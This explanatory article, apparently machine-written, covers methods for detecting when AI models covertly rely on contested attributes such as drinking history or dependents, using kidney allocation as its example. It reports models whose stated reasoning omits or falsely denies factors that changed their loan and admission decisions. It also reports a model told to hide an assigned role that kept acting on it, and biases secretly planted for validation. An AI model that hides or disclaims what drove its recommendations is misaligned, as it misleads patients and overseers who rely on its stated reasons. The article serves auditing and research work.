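# Detecting hidden use of morally contested attributes in AI recommendations

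## What contested attributes are and when their use is covert

Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can compare applicants for a kidney, a grant or a loan. Given two applicants' files, a model will choose one and write a paragraph of reasons. Researchers want to know whether those reasons match what influenced the choice. This is hardest to judge when people disagree about which facts should count.

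Suppose two patients need the same donated kidney. They are the same age, have waited equally long and match the organ equally well, and their doctors rate their medical outlook the same. Candidate A used to drink heavily and has two dependent children. Candidate B has never drunk and has no dependents. A transplant team asks a model for a recommendation, and it picks Candidate B, citing general suitability. This answer doesn't show whether the model counted the drinking against A, gave the children no weight, or did neither.

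An attribute is contested when people disagree about whether it is morally relevant to a decision and the law does not clearly forbid using it in that decision. Examples include a person's drinking history and number of dependents. A protected attribute, such as race or sex, is one that anti-discrimination law restricts as a ground for decisions, though an attribute protected in one setting may not be protected in another. If a model's loan approvals shift with an applicant's race, a tester can judge the result against an existing rule. But if its recommendations about who should receive a kidney shift with the number of children a patient has, the tester has shown only that the attribute influences the model, not that this is a fault, because some readers will think the model got it right.

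### Responsibility, social worth and dependents

Three kinds of contested attribute recur in disputes over scarce medical treatment. The first is responsibility for one's illness, which covers conduct that may have caused it, such as drinking or smoking. The second is social worth, which covers what a person contributes or might yet contribute to society. People have measured it by things such as occupation, education and criminal record. The third is having dependents, usually children or elderly parents, who rely on the patient for care or income.

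The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body of US doctors, rejects all three. Its *Allocating Limited Health Care Resources* (2022), an opinion in the AMA's code of ethics, limits allocation policies to criteria of medical need, such as urgency and likely benefit, and excludes social worth and a patient's contribution to the illness. In a 1993 report explaining the reasons, the AMA's ethics council argued that people blame patients selectively, since few would move a heart patient down the list for having a stressful, well-paid job or refuse intensive care to an injured skydiver, but drinkers are treated this way. Some causes of drinking, such as family history, are also outside the drinker's control. The council argued against using social worth on the grounds that a society with many values has no single measure of contribution, and that patients would lose confidence in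 doctors who weighed their usefulness. It treated priority for people with dependents as another form of social worth.

In a UK opinion survey, *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, 57% of participants said that having young children or elderly relatives in need of care should count in a patient's favour, while 41% were neutral. The researchers noted that this departs from professional guidance and suggested that participants may have been adding up the losses to the family or may have regarded childcare as an essential service.

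*Ethics of allocation of donor organs*, a review, reports that lay people consistently want a patient's "own fault" to count when organs are allocated. It argues that this preference should not be followed, because addiction is a treatable illness whose causes patients largely do not control. Participants in *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, a focus-group study, were ambivalent about fault, and some wanted to use it only as a stand-in for how much the patient would benefit.

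*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of the disagreement. It uses human answers to 14 choices between two kidney patients, described only by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. About 17% of the answers went against the majority. That average includes many choices with no trade-off, because nine of the 14 pairs differed in a single attribute. Majorities favoured the lighter drinker and the patient with more dependents. These two preferences conflict in the running example, where drinking history favours Candidate B and number of children favours Candidate A.

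### The Seattle committee

The best-known attempt to choose patients by such facts took place in Seattle. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, devised a tube that let people with permanent kidney failure use a dialysis machine, which cleans the blood, repeatedly. The centre that opened in January 1962 could treat about nine patients. The county medical society appointed seven unpaid, anonymous citizens to choose among applicants whom doctors had already found medically suitable. The journalist Alexander (1962), whose *Life* magazine article made the committee famous, described them as a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon.

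The members discussed drawing straws, then settled on a list of factors that included income, education, occupation, future potential and number of dependents. Alexander reconstructed one meeting, where they had two places for five candidates. The housewife observed that a chemist and an accountant had the best education, if the aim was service to society. The labor leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a very young widow with six. The members gave the places to a businessman with three children who was active in his church, and to an aircraft worker with six children. Alexander wrote that a candidate would improve his chances by having many children and no money.

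Ross's *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America* (2012) names social worth as the committee's primary criterion and records that bioethicists condemned it as highly discriminatory. The most quoted attack came from David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier in the *UCLA Law Review* in 1967. According to Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought*, they accused the selectors of measuring people by a "middle-class suburban value system" and called the Pacific Northwest no place for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They did not know which selection method was best, but they preferred any of the alternatives they considered to comparing social worth case by case.

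Christopher Blagg, a former director of the centre, estimates in University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole* that the committee saw 80 medically suitable cases between 1962 and 1967 and turned down 20. More money then ended the problem for dialysis. The committee stopped selecting patients in 1971, and in 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to most people with kidney failure. Money could not solve the problem for transplantation, because funding does not produce enough kidneys. The argument over social worth was not fully settled either. In 2009, Sanford reports, an ethics subcommittee advising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cited the Seattle uproar when it rejected ranking ventilator patients by their overall worth to society. It called giving priority to health workers because they save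 others "highly controversial" and left the question open.

### How twenty people would allocate a kidney

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) examined the reasons behind the survey totals in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Between January and July 2024, they interviewed 20 members of the US public recruited online. Each participant imagined joining a hospital committee writing new rules for kidney allocation, said which facts about a patient should and should not count, and then talked through three choices between pairs of patients.

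Twelve participants thought that dependents mattered, typically because the transplant would help more people or keep children out of foster care. One spoke of placing "a little bit higher value on the life that is supporting other lives". Others thought dependents were medically irrelevant, or that it was unfair to penalise people without children. Among those who wanted to count dependents, some considered only whether a patient had any, while others gave weight only to young children. Two participants changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

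Participants also disagreed about lifestyle. Some treated past drinking or smoking as a clue to whether the patient would take care of a new kidney. Others wanted to hold patients accountable for their past behaviour, which one participant said "should absolutely matter" if the patient had been warned of the danger. Still others thought that old habits should not count, or that what mattered was whether the patient had since had treatment for addiction. Participants were just as divided over criminal records and contributions to society.

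Almost all participants said without prompting that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation were irrelevant. In this sample, then, protected attributes differed from contested ones in how much people agreed about them, as well as in law. The sample was only twenty people, who were mostly women and leaned liberal on social questions, so it cannot show how common each opinion is. Still, thoughtful people in it reached opposite conclusions about the same drinking history and could explain why.

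A few participants in the study worried that their own lives led them to favour certain patients, for example because they were parents themselves, and hoped that an AI would be more objective. A model that covertly favoured parents would reproduce the bias they wanted to avoid. Keswani and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not check whether unstated considerations had influenced participants' choices. That check is easier with a language model, because a researcher can submit the same file a thousand times with one fact changed, and the model keeps no memory between runs.

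### Reliance and covert reliance

A model shows reliance on an attribute when its recommendation, or the probability of that recommendation, changes because the attribute changes while everything else stays fixed. Probability comes in because models usually generate text with an element of chance, so one question can draw different answers on different runs. For Candidate A's drinking history, reliance means that this difference is not zero:

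P(model recommends A | A is a former heavy drinker) − P(model recommends A | A has never drunk)

with every other line of both files held the same. To invent some figures, suppose that the model picks Candidate A in 40 of 100 runs with the file as it stands, and in 65 of 100 once an editor has rewritten A as a lifelong non-drinker. The drinking history then costs A 25 percentage points. The two versions of the case form a counterfactual pair, meaning that they differ only in the attribute under test. If the model gives two different decisions on them, the pair is discordant. Simply comparing how often the model picks A and how often it picks B would not do. The candidates differ in drinking and in dependents at once, and a model that leaned heavily on both could end up choosing each candidate half the time.

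A model's reliance on a contested attribute is covert when its stated reasons omit the attribute or deny that it played a role. Those reasons may appear in an explanation that accompanies the answer or in a chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. When a model mentions the attribute as a consideration in either place, researchers call this verbalization.

A chain of thought can omit factors that influenced a model's decision, because it is text the model generates, even though it looks like a record of how the model decided. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from lending. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, received two versions of a loan application that differed only in a single sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other, and its reasoning never cited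 religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when rejecting the application and as outweighed by creditworthiness when approving it. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Religion is a protected attribute, but a model could also use an applicant's drinking history without citing it.

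Setting what the model uses against what it states gives four cases. In the running example, with the drinking history as the attribute under test, they look like this:

| Case | Recommendation after an editor makes A a lifelong non-drinker | Reasons the model gave for choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Used and stated | Switches to A | B has no history of heavy drinking |
| Used and unmentioned | Switches to A | B is the more suitable candidate overall |
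| Used and denied | Switches to A | B is more suitable; A's past drinking played no part |
| Cited but not used | Stays with B | B has no history of heavy drinking |

Covert reliance includes both use that a model doesn't mention and use that it denies. Denial is arguably more misleading, because a reviewer who searches the reasons for the word "drinking" will find a reassurance that it didn't matter. Some definitions exclude denied use. Arcuschin and colleagues look for "unverbalized bias" and count a remark that something is "not a factor" as verbalization, so a model that uses the drinking history while disclaiming it would fall outside their category. They don't count mere repetition as verbalization, so a model that summarises the file, drinking included, and then argues from other facts has not verbalized the drinking in their sense.

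A model can do harm by citing an attribute it did not use. Candidate A might spend months gathering proof of sobriety for an appeal, even though the cited reason never affected the outcome.

Models rarely cite an influential factor in every response or in none. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore count such a factor as unverbalized if the model cites it in no more than 30% of its responses to discordant pairs. In the religion test, the model cited the factor in 12.4% of these responses, so it counted as unverbalized even though the model sometimes gave it as a reason.

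### Influence, wrongdoing and intent

A finding of reliance describes what a model does, not whether it should do it. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions, and leave it to a further review to decide whether a factor is inappropriate for the task. The drinking history shows why that review is needed. A model might use it to predict how long the new kidney will last (predictive use) or to judge Candidate A less deserving (moral use), and many people would accept only the predictive use.

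The objection to concealing the use of a contested attribute applies even if the use itself is defensible. The AMA asks doctors to explain allocation policies to the public and to the patients who are denied treatment. Someone who believes that parents should come first still has reason to want that preference disclosed so that Candidate B can dispute it.

A model's reliance on an attribute is covert if the attribute affects its recommendation and its stated reasons omit or deny this, whether or not anyone, or anything, set out to hide it. Someone who depends on those reasons to supervise the model is misled either way. People can also give incomplete reasons without intending to. *Questions of Life and Death*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that later scrutiny of the Seattle selections found that middle-aged, middle-class white men had stood the best chance. "We were never consciously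 aware of these biases," said John Darrah, the minister on the committee. He was aware of another leaning, and admitted that he had at times favoured patients with many dependent children. The AMA's 1993 report describes a similar failure among doctors, who may believe they are judging only the likelihood of benefit while an unconscious prejudice against drinkers affects their judgment.

Researchers disagree about where to look for evidence that a model used a contested attribute. Some study the model's behaviour by changing the attribute, holding the rest of the case fixed and checking whether the recommendation changes. Others look for the attribute in the internal computations that produce the answer. A third group asks the model what influenced its choice.

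## The first view: change the attribute and watch the recommendation

Behavioural testing changes one fact in a model's input and compares its recommendations before and after, without examining the model's internals. Economists used this method earlier to test human employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that résumés with White-sounding names received about 50% more calls from employers than matched résumés with Black-sounding names.

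The main argument for the method is that it measures reliance directly. If the model picks Candidate A more often after one edit to the drinking history, the tester has seen the edit change the recommendation. Researchers who look inside a model still have to show that the signal they find affects the answer, and those who question a model still have to show that its reply is true.

Testing also requires no help from the developer. Anyone who can send a model text and read its answer can run the test, including a hospital or a regulator studying a commercial model whose inner workings are secret. Testing is fairly cheap, too. Arcuschin and colleagues spent about $5,000 on an audit that collected nearly 2.3 million test responses from seven models.

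The method also does not depend on the model's honesty. Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, agree or disagree with political statements. When they told it to answer as a radical Republican, its rate of agreement rose by 32 percentage points, and its reasoning mentioned the role 48% of the time. When they also told it to hide the role, the mentions disappeared, but the rate of agreement still rose by 39 points.

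### Building counterfactual pairs

To test whether the drinking history affects the recommendation, an editor changes one line of Candidate A's file from "drank heavily for ten years" to "has never drunk alcohol". Keeping everything else fixed is hard. If the file also mentions a support group for recovering drinkers, the edited version contradicts itself, and the contradiction may affect the recommendation. If the file mentions a damaged liver, deleting that line as well would change A's medical outlook, so a different recommendation could no longer be attributed to the drinking history alone.

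Researchers can avoid such problems by writing the files from scratch. Tan, Khoo and colleagues did this in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models acting as recruiters in Singapore. They had a model write one neutral résumé for each of 100 job descriptions, then added a final section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. They made five versions for each of the eight combinations of ethnicity and gender, which gave 4,000 marked résumés. The versions of each résumé differed only in the final section.

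Several of Tan and colleagues' choices carry over to the kidney case. They gave every neutral résumé a small weakness, such as slightly too little experience, so that an added detail could raise or lower its score. A kidney test needs similarly close cases. If Candidate A were far ahead on medical grounds, drinking history would not change the choice, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the model ignores drinking. Tan and colleagues also ran each head-to-head comparison twice, with the order of the candidates reversed, because models often favour an option for its position.

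They also had to decide what a neutral file looks like. They left out the final section, reasoning that almost any hobby hints at someone's background. Someone testing kidney recommendations must also choose between a file that doesn't mention alcohol and one that describes a lifelong non-drinker. These can give different results, since a model may count never having drunk in the patient's favour but infer nothing from a file that doesn't mention alcohol.

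The tester should also keep the instructions that the hospital will use. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short rationale before the verdict did not consistently make the models fairer, and widened the gaps between groups for some. A model tested without a request for reasons may therefore behave differently if the hospital asks for them.

Changing one attribute can unintentionally signal others. In the Singapore résumés, Gemini 3 Flash could identify a candidate's ethnicity almost perfectly from the final section, but it mostly failed once the researchers removed the languages. Arcuschin and colleagues faced the same problem when one model favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish. To test whether language skills in general had this effect, they tried French, German and Mandarin on four other models. Spanish raised the rate of interview offers by 3.5 to 5 percentage points, while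 French and German made little difference and Mandarin gave mixed results. This suggests that the models were responding partly to the ethnicity that Spanish implies, although the samples were small and none of the effects survived correction for multiple tests. A patient's drinking or number of children could likewise hint at religion, age or ethnicity.

Each version of a pair also needs its own conversation. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models how strongly they would prioritise each of two patients for treatment, then repeated the question with one added sentence about, for example, which patient was a parent or a caregiver. In some runs the model could see its earlier answer, and in others it started afresh. The measured effect differed significantly between these two arrangements in 16 of the 32 combinations of model and attribute.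 A tester who edits the file midway through a conversation is therefore partly measuring how the model revises an answer it has already given. Gibson and colleagues also ran a version with the patients' descriptions swapped, because in the original the patient with the added attribute was also listed second and had slightly worse medical prospects.

### Varying several attributes at once

A counterfactual pair shows the effect of drinking for one combination of the patient's other attributes. The same drinking history might count heavily against a patient without children but hardly at all against a parent of two. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because six attributes with four possible values each give 4,096 different patients and more than eight million possible pairs. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains that researchers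 facing this problem instead estimate an average effect for each attribute.

The test uses a factorial design, which social scientists call a conjoint experiment when people rate or choose between profiles. The tester draws every attribute of every patient randomly and independently. Former drinkers and non-drinkers then have, on average, the same mix of ages, waiting times and dependents, so a simple difference in how often the model picks them estimates the effect of drinking. The same choices also provide an estimate of the effect of every other attribute.

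The usual measure is the average marginal component effect, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) credits to a 2014 paper by Hainmueller and colleagues. It is the average change in the probability that a profile is chosen when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed. For drinking, it is the sum, over every combination x of the other facts, of:

w(x) × [P(chosen | former heavy drinker, x) − P(chosen | never drunk, x)]

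where w(x) is the share of cases in which combination x occurs.

The average effect depends on these weights. Suppose that drinking lowers a childless patient's chance of being recommended by 30 percentage points and doesn't change a parent's. If half the patients in the test are parents, the average effect is 15 points, and if nine in ten are parents, it is 3. Effects in opposite directions can cancel out. A tester should therefore use a mix of patients that resembles the real waiting list and report results for important subgroups as well as the average.

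Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, used this design on a question with lower stakes. Twelve models each made about 3,000 choices among five invented hotels. The researchers randomized the hotels' ratings, prices, other features and order in the list. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30 points. A visible reply from management to guest reviews made no detectable difference. Because price was one of the attributes, the researchers could convert other effects into dollars, and they found that being first in the list was worth about $12 a night. In a test of kidney recommendations, researchers could similarly convert the effect of past drinking into an equivalent number of years on the waiting list, which a transplant committee might find easier to judge than percentage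 points.

Baig and colleagues also asked each model for its reasons, then compared how the features ranked in those reasons with how they ranked by effect on the model's choices. The two rankings agreed only in part, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement). List position and number of reviews affected the models' choices, but the models didn't name them as reasons. They also cited the hotel's brand more often than its tiny effect warranted.

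### An automated search for unmentioned influences

In these studies, people decided in advance which attributes to test. Arcuschin and colleagues also automated that choice, to find influences that nobody had thought to look for. They applied their method to decisions about whether to interview a job applicant (1,336 cases), approve a loan (2,500) or admit a student (1,500).

Their program sorts the cases into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 cases and proposes concepts that might affect a decision, such as an applicant's religion or the formality of the writing. o3 isn't given the tested model's answers, so it can't base its proposals on accidental patterns in them. For each concept, o3 also writes instructions for adding it to a case and for removing it.

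A second model follows those instructions to produce the counterfactual pairs. A third model grades a sample of the pairs on how cleanly they isolate the concept, and the program discards a concept if fewer than three-quarters of its sampled pairs get a good grade. This check removed 42% of the concepts. One edit meant to vary the prestige of an applicant's school replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a two-year degree from a community college, which also changed the level of education.

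The program then collects the tested model's answers to the unedited cases. It drops any concept that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of these answers, since the aim is to find influences the model doesn't mention. For the remaining concepts, the program sends the model both versions of 200 cases and roughly doubles the number of cases at each later stage. It records one answer per version.

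### Reading the results of 1,000 pairs

An invented kidney test shows how the program would analyse those answers. Suppose that a tester has 1,000 different cases, each with two patients, and makes two versions of each. In one version the first patient is a former heavy drinker, and in the other the same patient has never drunk. The model's choices come out as follows:

| | Never drunk: model picks this patient | Never drunk: model picks the other patient |
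|---|---|---|
| **Former drinker: model picks this patient** | 440 | 40 |
| **Former drinker: model picks the other patient** | 80 | 440 |

The model picks the patient 480 times as a former drinker and 520 times as a non-drinker, so the drinking history lowers the selection rate by 4 percentage points. The decision stays the same in 880 pairs. The other 120 pairs are discordant. The patient gets the kidney only as a non-drinker in 80 of them and only as a former drinker in 40.

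Some of these flips are bound to be chance, because a model can give different answers to the same file. Chance flips should go in both directions about equally often, so if drinking had no effect, the tester would expect roughly 60 each way. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how lopsided the split is. It squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their total:

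(80 − 40)² / (80 + 40) = 1,600 / 120 ≈ 13.3

If drinking had no effect, a value this large would occur only about once in 4,000 tests.

Pairing makes the estimate much more precise. Here the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 2 to 6 points. If the tester had treated the two sets of 1,000 answers as unrelated, the interval would have run from just below zero to more than 8 points, and the effect would have looked uncertain.

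Testing 100 harmless concepts at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms, so a program that tests many concepts needs a stricter standard. Arcuschin and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of concepts tested. The drinking result would pass with 100 concepts, where the McNemar statistic has to exceed about 12.1, but would narrowly fail with 200, where it has to exceed about 13.4.

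The program also stops some tests early, which cuts the cost by about a third. It accepts a concept before testing all the cases only if the evidence is very strong. After a fifth of the cases, the statistic must be five times as high as the final standard. The program drops a concept if its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%.

The last step is to check what the model disclosed. Suppose its reasoning names the drinking history as a consideration in 20 of the 120 discordant pairs, or 17%. This is below the 30% threshold, so the program would report the drinking history as an unverbalized influence. Arcuschin and colleagues look only at discordant pairs because those supply the evidence of influence. They chose 30% to allow for mistakes by the model that reads the reasoning, and most concepts in their data fell well above or below it.

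But the 17% figure may overstate the concealment. If about 80 of the 120 flips were chance, 40 in each direction, then drinking caused only about 40. If all 20 mentions were among those 40, the model would have disclosed the drinking in half the cases where it mattered. One way to estimate the number of chance flips is to reword the file without changing any facts and count how often the recommendation flips.

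### What the search found

Across the seven models, all released in 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found 52 statistically significant influences that the models mostly left unmentioned. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points and averaged 3.4. Some of the 52 come from testing the same attribute in different ways, such as changing an applicant's first name or pronouns. Nearly all concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and in the six models the researchers analysed most closely, every one of these effects favoured women or minorities. The rest involve language skills and writing style. For example, three models were more likely to approve loans for applicants whose English seemed more proficient.

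The 3.7-percentage-point effect of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's recommendations is one of the 52 and would arise by chance less than once in a million tests. Ethnicity had a larger effect on the same model's loan decisions, 6 points, but the model mentioned it in only 1.7% of discordant responses. One pair of applications described a janitor with an income of $156,564. The model rejected the version that identified him as Caucasian, describing the income as suspiciously high for a janitor and raising the possibility of fraud. It approved the loan when he was identified as African American, and described the same income as strong.

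For 17 of the 52 effects, the confidence interval in the paper includes zero even though McNemar's test was significant. This is less worrying than it looks, because the researchers used an interval formula for two unrelated groups, which ignores the pairing. A more serious limitation is that, with samples of the usual size, they could reliably detect only effects of at least about 4 or 5 points, so they probably missed many influences as small as the ones they found.

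None of the 52 effects concerns family status or dependents, and the paper reports no separate result for either. The models may still have used them. The program may never have proposed them, or it may have dropped them because the models mentioned them too often or the effects were too small to detect.

To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, by instructing it to favour certain applicants either secretly or openly. The program found 34 of the 40 secret biases, always in the right direction, and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. This is a good result, but the test was easy. For the secret biases, the researchers told the model to "always" approve or reject certain applicants, whereas the natural effects changed only a few decisions in every hundred.

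The method was also fairly consistent. In five runs of the loan test on a smaller Gemma model, the program found a gender effect every time, a preference for formal writing four times, and a preference for ethnic minorities twice, and no run contradicted another. A single run can therefore miss a real influence, but the influences it reports are more dependable.

### When a denial counts as disclosure

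Arcuschin and colleagues count a dismissal such as "not a factor" as verbalization, so their program can count a false denial as disclosure. Suppose that in the kidney test the model gives drinking as a reason in 20 discordant pairs, as before, and in another 30 writes that the patient's past drinking played no part in the decision. Drinking now counts as verbalized in 50 of the 120 pairs, or 42%. The program would drop it as a disclosed influence, even though the flips show that it affected the recommendations and the model repeatedly wrote that it did not. The rule makes sense for finding influences that the reasoning never mentions, since a supervisor who reads a dismissal can at least see that the attribute came up.

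Arcuschin and colleagues' results for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast show how a denial can be counted as disclosure. Of the thirty concepts that had unmentioned effects on at least one other model, only three had such effects on Grok. The program dropped the other 27 because Grok mentioned them or because their effects were not significant. In some of those mentions, Grok openly used the attribute. In university admissions, for example, it guessed applicants' ethnicity from their names and credited them for adding diversity. But in loan decisions, it sometimes described an applicant's background as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Grok's short list of hidden influences is therefore weak evidence that it is more open than other models.

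### Adapting the method to contested attributes

An audit of drinking or dependents should start with a list of attributes chosen by people, because a program may not propose either one. The method allows this, as Arcuschin and colleagues did it in their test of four languages. A short list also makes effects easier to detect, because with three attributes instead of 100, the McNemar statistic only has to exceed about 5.7. The tester can still run the automatic search as well, in case the model responds to something that nobody on the transplant team has considered.

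The bigger change is to stop discarding attributes that the model mentions. Models may avoid citing race, but they would probably cite a kidney patient's drinking, which many people would regard as medically relevant. In the loan test, the program discarded about 97% of the statistically significant concepts for each of two related models because the models had cited them. Some discarded effects are very large. Proficiency in English raised one model's rate of interview offers by 21.5 percentage points, but it isn't among the 52 findings because the model cited it in 79% of responses. A similar effect of drinking on kidney recommendations would matter to patients and doctors even if the model always disclosed it. The audit should therefore report the size of every effect and how often the model disclosed it.

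The tester should also sort the model's explanations into four groups, according to whether drinking is given as a reason, said not to have mattered, merely repeated from the file, or left out. Humans will need to check some of this sorting. When Arcuschin and colleagues used a model to read the reasoning, its classifications matched human judgments 84% of the time, and its most common mistake was to treat a passing mention as a reason. Passing mentions will be frequent in kidney cases, because a model that compares two patients usually begins by summarising their files.

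Sorting each explanation separately also avoids a weakness of the 30% threshold. If the model gave drinking as a reason in 48 of the 120 discordant pairs, or 40%, the program would classify drinking as disclosed. But in the other 72 pairs, someone reading the explanations would not have learned that drinking might be why the recommendation changed.

Even a careful audit of 1,000 cases gives only an average effect, which may not describe Candidate A. An average effect of 4 points could mean that a drinking history slightly lowers every patient's chances, or that it decides a few close cases and doesn't affect the rest. To find out how it affected A, the tester has to run A's file many times with the drinking history and many times without it.

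## The second view: look inside the model

Running Candidate A's file with and without the drinking history shows how much that history affects the recommendation, but only if someone thinks to vary it. An attribution method assigns shares of a model's output to parts of its input, or to representations inside the model. Nobody has to choose an attribute to test first, so the method can reveal an influence that nobody suspected. If it analyzes representations inside the model, it can also show where the influence arises, and an engineer can then remove that influence and see whether the recommendation changes.

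### Dividing a recommendation among the facts

The best-known way to assign shares is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the contributors who produced it together. In the kidney case, the contributors are facts about Candidate A, and the total is the amount by which they change the probability that the model recommends A. A fact's share is the average change when it joins the file, taken over every order in which the facts could join:

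φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of facts, and the sum runs over every set S of the other facts. |S| is the number of facts in S, and v(S) is the probability that the model recommends A when the file contains those facts.

The tester must also choose a baseline, which is what the file contains in place of a fact that hasn't joined yet. Suppose that A is 45, and that the baseline is a 60-year-old who has never drunk and has no children. Candidate B stays the same throughout: 45, never drunk, no children. Three facts give eight versions of A's file, and these are invented probabilities that the model recommends A in each:

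| Candidate A's history | Aged 60 | Aged 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Never drunk, no children | 30% | 50% |
| Never drunk, two children | 45% | 65% |
| Former heavy drinker, no children | 15% | 35% |
| Former heavy drinker, two children | 20% | 40% |

Drinking joins first in two of the six possible orders, and lowers the probability from 30% to 15%. It joins after age alone in one order (50% to 35%), after the children alone in one (45% to 20%), and last in two (65% to 40%). Its share is:

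(2 × −15 − 15 − 25 + 2 × −25) / 6 = −120 / 6 = −20 percentage points

The same calculation gives +10 points for the children and +20 for age. The three shares add up to 10 points, which is the difference between A's real file (40%) and the baseline (30%).

The −20 doesn't match the effect of any single edit because the two facts interact. Children add 15 points for a non-drinker but only 5 for a former drinker, and the Shapley value splits that 10-point difference evenly between the two facts. Without the drinking, Candidate A's figure would have been 65% instead of 40%, a change of 25 points rather than 20.

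The shares also depend on the baseline. If the baseline patient is a 60-year-old non-drinker with two children, the children's share falls to zero and drinking's becomes −25. If the baseline patient is a former heavy drinker, drinking's share is zero, although the model and its eight answers are the same. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) showed that different versions of the method give very different results, and that some assign credit to features the model never uses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains how this can happen. One version splits credit between facts that tend to occur together, so a patient's past drinking could receive credit even if the model used only the liver damage that often goes with it.

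Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that the shares may not add up to the total if the tester queries the model again each time the calculation needs a probability, because the model can give different answers for the same file. The tester can avoid this by storing one figure for each version of the file and reusing it, as in the calculation above.

### What attribution can turn up

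Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, applied Shapley values to every word of a prompt that asked a model to choose between a cheap, slow flight and a fast, expensive one. For one model, the two prices and two travel times together received 11.2% of the credit for the choice. The most influential of the prompt's 49 pieces was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer A or B. A tester comparing flights would probably never have thought to check that instruction. In the model that responded most to the prices and times, they received a median of 37.7% of the credit across 16 versions of the question.

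The method requires a lot of computation because each extra fact doubles the number of versions. Mohammadi estimates that a prompt of about fifty words takes tens of thousands of queries. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which defends the method for financial uses of language models, also lists the amount of computation as a limitation.

Gradient-based methods need much less computation but require access to the model's internals. A model converts text into numbers, and a gradient measures how much the output would change if one of those numbers changed very slightly. A single calculation gives the gradients for the whole input. Because the effect of a tiny change may not predict the effect of removing a fact, a method called Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Its results therefore also depend on the choice of baseline.

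Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Their result covers neural networks and tasks such as identifying features that a model should not be using. They also found that once a tester has a specific question, running the model repeatedly can give better answers. To learn whether drinking lowers A's chances, the tester should edit the drinking line and run the model again. Attribution is more useful for suggesting which line to edit.

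### Represented or used?

The other branch of attribution examines what happens inside the model between the file and the answer. As a language model processes text, each layer turns every word or word fragment into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in space and look for directions in that space that correspond to concepts.

A linear probe is a simple way to find one. The tester collects activations from many files, some about former heavy drinkers and some about non-drinkers, and fits a formula that predicts which kind of file each came from:

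P(former drinker) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe predicts well on files that weren't used to train it, the activations contain information about drinking.

This doesn't show that the model used the information, because a model that can summarise Candidate A's file must represent the drinking somewhere, even if the drinking doesn't affect its choice. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes probing, which tests whether information is present, from interventions, which test whether part of a model contributes to its behaviour.

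One such intervention is activation patching. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to find where information about a user's identity changes a model's answers. In the kidney case, the tester would run A's real file, save the activations at one layer, and swap them in while running the version in which A never drank. If the swap makes the model favour B more strongly, information at that layer affects the choice. Repeating the swap at other layers shows where the influence arises. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, researchers can save time by using gradients to estimate each swap's effect and running only the most promising swaps in full.

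### Removing a direction

Ablation removes information instead of swapping it in. To ablate a concept, the tester needs its direction, which is usually the average activation for one group of files minus the average for the other, scaled to length 1. If u is that direction, the edited activation is:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

The term h · u measures how far the activation extends along u, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

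Suppose that a model has only two numbers in each activation, and that former drinkers average (5, 5) while non-drinkers average (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). If Candidate A's activation is (9, 2), then h · u = 5.4 + 1.6 = 7, and ablation gives:

(9, 2) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, −3.6)

Suppose A's activation would have been (6, −2) if A had never drunk. This extends 2 units along u, and removing them also gives (4.8, −3.6). The two versions of A are now identical, so the rest of the model processes them identically. If the model recommended the former drinker less often than the version who never drank before the edit, and both equally often after it, this is good evidence that the direction carried the influence. Removing a random direction should not have the same effect.

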